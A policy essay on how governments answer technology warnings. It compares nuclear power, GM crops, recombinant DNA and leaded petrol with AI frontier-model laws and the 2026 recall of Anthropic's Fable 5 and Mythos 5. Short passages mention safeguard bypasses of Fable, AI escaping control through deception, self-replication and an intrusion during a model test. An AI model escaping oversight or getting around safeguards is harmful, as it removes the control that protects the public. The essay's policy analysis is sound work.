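On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. People within 50 miles received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation dose of a chest X-ray, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* (2024), and long-term studies found no detectable effect on public health. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nevertheless suspended licensing and issued hundreds of new requirements, which it applied to reactors that were already running or half built.

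Ted Nordhaus, who wrote that essay, had earlier helped to compile a history of construction costs. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, covered 349 reactors in seven countries. They used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if a company had built the plant in one night. American reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones, and their median construction time was 2.2 times as long. Costs for this group reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

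Nordhaus mainly blames regulation, but costs were rising long before the accident. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, calculates that construction costs rose by 190 percent among the 48 reactors begun in or after 1967 and finished before the accident. Nordhaus replies that regulation contributed to this earlier rise too. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that nuclear regulators had to take full account of a new environmental law. Licensing stopped for about two years, and reactors completed under the revised rules cost about 25 percent more than earlier ones. A 25 percent increase still seems to leave much of the 190 percent rise unexplained, though the two figures compare different groups of reactors.

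The 2.8-fold jump also exaggerates the effect of the accident, because any project already badly delayed in 1979 ended up in the later, more expensive group, whatever had caused the delay.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that indirect expenses, such as engineering services and site supervision, made up 72 percent of the increase in cost for a standard type of plant between 1976 and 1987. The people who kept the cost database blamed multiplying safety rules, but also rework, constant redesign and low morale. Eash-Gates and colleagues also modelled the containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor, and attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with construction, and the rest to new designs and falling productivity. In one survey,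 workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management and problems such as missing tools and materials.

The estimate that regulation caused 30 percent of the rise in containment building costs is probably too low for regulation as a whole, because some of the design changes also served safety. It also doesn't apply to a whole nuclear plant, since the building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the total. Regulation was clearly a large cause of rising plant costs, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the increase.

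The data are also in dispute. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest and that the cost history had ignored problems with the French figures. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, answered that critics were confusing different measures of cost. Delayed plants run up more interest, so including it would make the increase after the accident look larger, and the objection about interest therefore does not help clear regulation of blame.

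American utilities had already begun to abandon nuclear power before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Hansen and Tickner report that 191 reactors were planned or under construction in September 1974, and that utilities had deferred 122 of them and cancelled nine by late 1975. From 1975 to 1978 they ordered only 11. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The accident made the decline worse. Costs rose less in France, where the public heard about the same accident but a state-owned utility built a few standard designs.

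Nordhaus accepts that some of the new American rules may have improved safety. Their worst feature was that the NRC could change a plant's requirements during construction. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, notes that it took until May 2025 for an executive order to direct the NRC to set clearer limits on such changes, and that Congress had not put the limits into law.

### The European freeze on modified crops

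Europeans had recently had a food scandal when genetically modified crops reached them, though the crops themselves had no equivalent of Three Mile Island. In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The first large shipments of modified American soya arrived that autumn. By 1999 several supermarket chains had removed modified ingredients from their own products, although no law required it.

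After October 1998 the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. The freeze was not written into any law, so companies with stalled applications had no published criteria to meet and no refusal to appeal. It therefore failed the test of process, whatever the risk was. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the freeze had caused "undue delay" but did not decide whether the crops were safe.

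The EU adopted labelling and tracing rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in May 2004, mostly for imports. In the early 2020s, the only genetically modified crop that European farmers grew commercially was still an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. A 2015 law allows EU governments to ban cultivation without evidence of a risk to health or the environment, and most governments quickly used it.

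In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that genetically modified food was riskier to eat than other food. Hansen and Tickner had left the question of modified crops open in 2013. If the National Academies are right, the freeze was also out of proportion to the risk to consumers. But fear was not the only reason for the freeze. Many European farmers had little to gain from the crops and competed with Americans who grew them, so their governments could protect them without losing much political support.

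### Recombinant DNA: a warning followed by looser rules

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until someone had assessed the dangers. Scientists largely complied, although nobody had been hurt and the letter described the hazards only as possible.

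About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched each experiment's estimated risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this principle into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to the kind of sealed facility used for the deadliest germs. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few experiments.

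The warning about recombinant DNA frightened some politicians. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a panel of residents, who heard from both sides and recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none became law. Meanwhile, experiments suggested that the standard laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978, and within a few years it had exempted most experiments. In 1982, the FDA approved human insulin made with recombinant DNA.

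James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the episode as an overreaction. Some researchers lost time, but the delay was short and the rules loosened as evidence came in. This is therefore a fairly clear case of an early warning that did not lead to lasting heavy-handed regulation.

It was also an easy case in some ways. Most of the research took place in universities that depended on NIH funding, so one agency could enforce the rules and change them. Few companies had yet invested in the technique. AI developers, by contrast, are rich private companies in rival countries, and no single funder could impose a pause on them or lift it.

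### False alarms and ignored warnings

Nuclear power and modified crops are famous because strict rules followed the alarm, so they can't show how often that happens. Hansen and Tickner tried to count needless rules more systematically. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called over-regulation or a false alarm. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence supported at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. For each case they looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at national reviews, and then at individual studies.

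| Hansen and Tickner's classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four false positives were all American. In one, President Ford decided in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Officials suspended the programme that December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. The other three were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the FDA's long reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

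Four out of 88 is a minimum, though a low one for a list that came largely from critics of regulation. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless and regulated, the total would be 36, or 41 percent. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) also disputes the 28 "real" risks. It responds to an earlier article on the same cases, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which Cox says treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Love Canal shows how much such judgements matter. Kuran and Sunstein cite a 1982 EPA study, based on 6,000 samples, that found no evidence of environmental contamination there.

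Hansen and Tickner published their classification of every case so that others could check it, and they admit that other researchers might count differently. A larger limitation is that they assessed whether a risk existed, not whether the rule was heavy-handed. A reactor accident is a real danger, so nuclear power could never count as a false positive by their definition, however excessive the rules were. Their review is good evidence that governments seldom regulate purely imaginary dangers, but it is little help in judging how often governments overreact to real ones.

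The review is a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes on how governments respond to warnings. The first volume, from 2001, contained only cases in which warnings led to no preventive action. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. In the second volume, the agency counts five case studies of precautionary action among 34. Because the editors were looking for late action, these proportions don't show how governments usually respond, but the cases show how much harm late action can do.

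American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 to make engines run more smoothly. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and several cities and states banned the fuel. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhaust would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before anyone noticed. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925 while the Surgeon General appointed a committee. After about seven months the committee found no good grounds for a ban and called for further research. Sales resumed, and for the next four decades scientists paid by the industry did most of that research.

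The EPA did not begin to reduce lead in petrol until the 1970s, about half a century after Henderson correctly warned against it. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters, largely because of the change in fuel. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

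### What separated measured responses from harsh ones

Four conditions might explain why some governments responded more moderately than others: whether there was a visible accident, whether officials had workable options ready, whether people trusted the institution in charge, and whether that institution could easily change the rules.

| Case | Visible accident | Options ready | Trust in the institution | Ease of changing the rules | Response |
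|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, from 1979 | Yes | Few for half-built plants | Damaged by the accident | Low | Harsh |
| Modified crops, from 1998 | No, but a recent food scandal | No agreed labelling and tracing rules | Low | Low | Harsh |
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | No | Containment levels from Asilomar | Fairly high | High | Measured |
| Leaded petrol, from 1924 | Yes | Bans or more research | Fairly high | High at first | Too weak |

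Visible accidents don't explain why some technologies got harsh rules and others didn't. Nuclear power and leaded petrol both had accidents, but the responses were opposite. Responses also differed between modified crops and recombinant DNA, which had no accidents. The accident at the lead plant led to bans and a suspension of sales, but a trusted committee then wrongly reassured people. So trust makes a moderate response more likely, but that response can still be wrong.

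The other conditions fit better, but four cases can't show which of them mattered. All three were favourable for recombinant DNA and unfavourable for modified crops. Knowing how a case ended can also easily bias judgments of the conditions. For example, someone might call rules easy to change because officials did change them. A proper test would need dozens of alarms, chosen before anyone knew how governments had responded, and independent judges to rate the conditions.

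Other cases also support the argument for having options ready. Congress used existing work when it passed the Superfund law after Love Canal and the oil spill law after the *Exxon Valdez*. The argument for reversible rules depends less on history, because a mistake does less harm if officials can correct it quickly. But they don't always correct it quickly, even when the rule is mild. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin because it had caused cancer in rats. After people who relied on the sweetener protested, Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the effect in rats did not apply to humans, but Congress did not repeal the label requirement until 2000.

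## What the warnings about AI have put into law

The best-known warnings about AI appeared within ten weeks of one another in the spring of 2023 and differed in what they proposed. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories did not stop quickly. On 16 May Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction, which proposed no measures.

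That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, responded to Altman's request by proposing a licensing body for advanced models, but the proposal never became law. More than three years after the warnings, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, and neither has ordered a general pause.

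### The first rules

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or basic calculations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. No known model had reached the higher threshold when Biden signed the order. The developer of a covered model had to tell the government about the training, its protections against theft and the results of safety tests, but did not have to publish anything or ask permission.

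The order does not cite the warnings, and Biden had other reasons to act. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and learned about voice cloning, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain added to his worries. But the order's definition of a dangerous model covers models that could escape human control through deception, an idea that probably came from AI safety arguments.

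The evidence that the warnings influenced law is better in Europe. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as hiring and policing. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act answered the Future of Life Institute's letter with one of their own. They disagreed with some of its more alarmist statements but accepted its core message, and they promised rules designed for very powerful general models. That September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech. But EU governments had already added general-purpose AI to their version of the Act in December 2022, so the warnings did not start the effort to regulate it.

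The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The preamble lists loss of control and self-replication among the risks to consider. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties or refusing a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

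### California's veto and the laws that followed

The most direct link between a 2023 warning and a bill is in California. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, and its political arm officially co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an auditor every year and report incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. For the most serious violations, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

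California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress had opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and he asked a group of researchers to advise him.

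Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which cites the researchers' work and also uses model size to decide which models it covers, so his objection to size thresholds was probably not decisive. Unlike the earlier bill, SB 53 did not ban unreasonably dangerous releases or require audits, and its fines were much smaller.

SB 53 is a transparency law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All developers above the computing threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million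 each. The law took effect in January 2026.

New York's RAISE Act became milder in much the same way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law follows California's model, drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

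Illinois went further in July 2026. Its SB 315 has the same maximum fines as New York's law, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. Legislators softened some details before passing the bill. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, they clarified what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets after hearing from Republicans, Anthropic and others, and specified that private citizens could not sue under the law. Most of SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

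### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that four other House members from both parties joined them. The draft would have made most of the states' requirements federal and would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. Large developers would have needed a licensed auditor within a year and a new audit every six months. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists fines of up to $1 million a day but no power to stop a model.

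Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) suggests that the draft's daily fine might be more lenient than California's $1 million per violation, because state law does not clearly limit the total for one day and a state could pursue several violations at once. But the draft would be harsher on a single violation that lasted a year, for which the fine could reach $365 million.

The draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure in detail:

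1. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It expires after 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.
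4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties are severe, but the power comes with published criteria, reasons, an appeal and an expiry date, so it does well on process and reversibility. One weakness is that courts can review an order during the provisional stage only on constitutional grounds, and a developer might lose 45 days of business in that time. Another is that the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which could include a risk that exists now even if no catastrophe is close. A cautious Secretary could stretch that wording to cover many models.

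The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has weaker protections. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to be able to shut the system down and report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The act requires any order to be proportionate but sets no expiry date. A company would first appeal to the department itself, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

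The bill's definition of an incident is both too broad and too narrow. It includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, so it could cover many minor malfunctions. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the definition might miss the Hugging Face intrusion, which began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

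Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that developers would not need the government's approval to release a model, or have to fix problems the agency found. The bill would therefore give the agency no power to delay a release, even if it discovered a serious danger.

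The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the strictest of the bills. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. In *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*, Stoll quotes penalties that include up to 20 years in prison. This definition might be broad enough to cover models already on sale, so a developer could face prison without knowing whether its product was legal. The bill would then fail the test of clear criteria, even if the danger justified a ban.

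### What passed, compared with what people asked for

The table shows how each measure stood in December 2026, with its place on the ladder from voluntary testing to a ban.

| Measure | Status | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | Trump revoked it in 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Report training, security and test results to the government | None in the order | Disclosure, to the government only |
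| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | In force | 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Disclosure, with a power to recall |
| California SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no unreasonably dangerous release | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Audit, with a ban on unsafe releases |
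| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Publish plans and model reports, report incidents | $1 million per violation | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Starts 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Much as in California, with 72-hour reporting | $1 million, then $3 million | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027, audits in 2028 | 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Audit |
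| Great American AI Act | Draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Published plans, audits every six months | $1 million a day | Audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger spenders | Published plans, audits, obeying emergency orders | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | Power to block |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | $100 million of computing and $500 million revenue | Shutdown ability, incident reports, obeying orders | $20 million a day | Power to block |
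| Secure AI Development Act | Bill | Frontier models | Access for the National Security Agency before release | Daily fines | Audit by the government |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Superintelligence and other advanced AI | Stop | "Corporate death penalty"; 20 years in prison | Pause and ban |

The laws that passed are far milder than a pause or a licensing requirement. No law in the table requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, and only the EU's allows regulators to take a model off the market. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million, or 0.01 percent of its revenue, for one violation in California.

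The state laws are not heavy-handed by the four tests. They apply to only a few companies, state attorneys general have to go to court to collect a fine, and an ordinary vote can repeal them. The EU's law comes closer to being heavy-handed because it burdens companies more, though they can appeal to the courts.

Legislators in both California and New York passed bills banning unreasonably dangerous AI releases, but the governors' objections led to laws without the ban. The warnings helped produce strict bills, which the usual vetoes and bargaining then weakened. Altman also changed his position, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies release AI systems would be disastrous.

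### Did the proposals become stricter as alarm grew?

Federal bills became stricter during 2026. Obernolte and Trahan's July bill included a power to stop a model, which the draft they released in June had lacked. In mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a similar power. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes another bill, planned by Representative Ro Khanna, that would impose criminal penalties on company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

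But the dates make it hard to credit the public alarm with starting these proposals. The text of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before the first news of the Hugging Face intrusion. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the launch to OpenAI's disclosure, but the disclosure could have affected only the bill's timing and publicity. Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned, and their announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

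The FRONTIER Act is more revealing because we can compare two drafts with the same main sponsors. The emergency power is unlikely to be a response to OpenAI's disclosure, because it was already in the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), whose file name bears the date of that disclosure. It is more likely a response to the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic in June. Trahan complained then that there was "No law. No process. No oversight" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her July bill made its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's strictest section therefore also limits a power that the government was already using without clear rules.

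Better models may also explain part of the change. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's later draft bill was milder than the FRONTIER Act in one respect. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The company was promoting the bill in October, just after the loudest month of warnings.

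Strict proposals also predate 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had earlier proposed licensing, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have required developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a forum post about the Sanders bill, notes that the bill's opening cites the 2023 pause letter and the warnings of AI company heads. This is unusually clear evidence that a warning influenced a strict measure, but the bill did not become law.

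### Are transparency laws already too heavy?

The available cost estimates for disclosure are low, though audits would cost more. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed version of Biden's reporting rule and estimated that compliance would take all the affected companies together about 5,000 hours a year. It expected no more than 15 companies to be above the thresholds. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, used several language models to estimate the work required by the RAISE Act before its amendment. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a company's first year. Asking chatbots is a weak method, but even at the highest estimate and $200 an hour, the total would be about $560,000, or roughly 0.1 percent of revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

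A better argument against these laws is that they may lock in the wrong safety practices. Amodei concedes that laws written before the risks were clear could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. SB 53 also punishes a company for breaking its own published plan, which gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. A developer that once set itself demanding targets might replace them with vague ones on its lawyers' advice, in which case the law would have made safety worse.

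Companies also have to deal with several sets of rules, though the laws in California, New York and Illinois seem closer to a single framework than to a patchwork. A company could meet most of the requirements in all three states by reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring one auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". Levi and colleagues, however, describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork.

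The usual reply to the argument that rules lock in bad practices is that disclosure requirements are the least likely to do so. A company writes its own plan and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The reports also give legislators the evidence they would need to write better rules. This answers the complaint about paperwork well, but it doesn't remove the incentive to write a vague plan. Public criticism or an auditor might discourage vagueness, but the Illinois audits check whether a company complies with the law and its own plan, and a plan that promises little is easy to comply with.

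Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official would set minimum requirements for the plans, and licensed auditors would judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate. This would make it harder for companies to get by with vague promises, but it would also give officials and auditors much more say over how companies build AI. Opponents of transparency laws fear that those laws will lead to this kind of control.

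## A government recall after a capability warning: Claude Mythos in 2026

In June 2026 the US government, without waiting for any of these bills, used its existing export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models from customers worldwide. Anthropic had spent the spring warning about what its models could do, so the recall looks very much like the crackdown that critics of alarm had predicted.

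### From a withheld model to a voluntary order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before other developers built similar models. Anthropic also said it was discussing the model's abilities with American officials.

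In 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a conference in Paris that the future of AI would be won "by building", not through concern about safety. By April 2026 he was more worried, according to Gokmen (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. After a White House briefing, he told the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX on a call that models like Mythos could enable cyberattacks that local governments were unprepared for. "We all need to work together on this," he said. Officials asked Anthropic to pause plans to give more operators of critical infrastructure access to the model, and the White House put its National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, in charge of the response.

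Anthropic and the government were already in court in a separate dispute. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the company to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and one federal judge called the label "Orwellian", but in April an appeals court declined to lift it.

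Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) describes this dispute and also reports that relations improved. David Sacks, who in October 2025 had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", left his job as White House AI adviser in March. In April, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met with Dario Amodei, and both sides called the meeting productive.

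By early May the White House was discussing a government review of new models. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. He signed a new version in private on 2 June. BGR describes it as scaled back, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two versions nearly identical.

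The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could let the government examine their models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The scheme would cover models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test to decide which ones qualified. That part of the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Though alarmed, the administration had chosen the mildest measure in the range from voluntary testing to a ban, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

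### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it. American and British government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch. On 10 June Amodei published his essay arguing that the government should have the power to block dangerous releases.

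Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Lau and colleagues, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Bessent about it, and Amodei refused when senior officials asked him to withdraw the models voluntarily.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

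Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, defended its decision, saying the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and had used export controls only when it refused.

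Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, disclosed something the company's first statement had left out: in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic said it had since tested eight other models, including some of its own weaker ones, two from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government were reviewing the same evidence.

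White House officials at first told Wired that they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around its safeguards, a standard that security experts said might be impossible to meet. They later accepted much less. On 26 June the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted all controls. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also blocked more harmless requests. According to Cyber Security News, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises in his letter to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it released current and future models, and disclose any malicious activity involving the two models.

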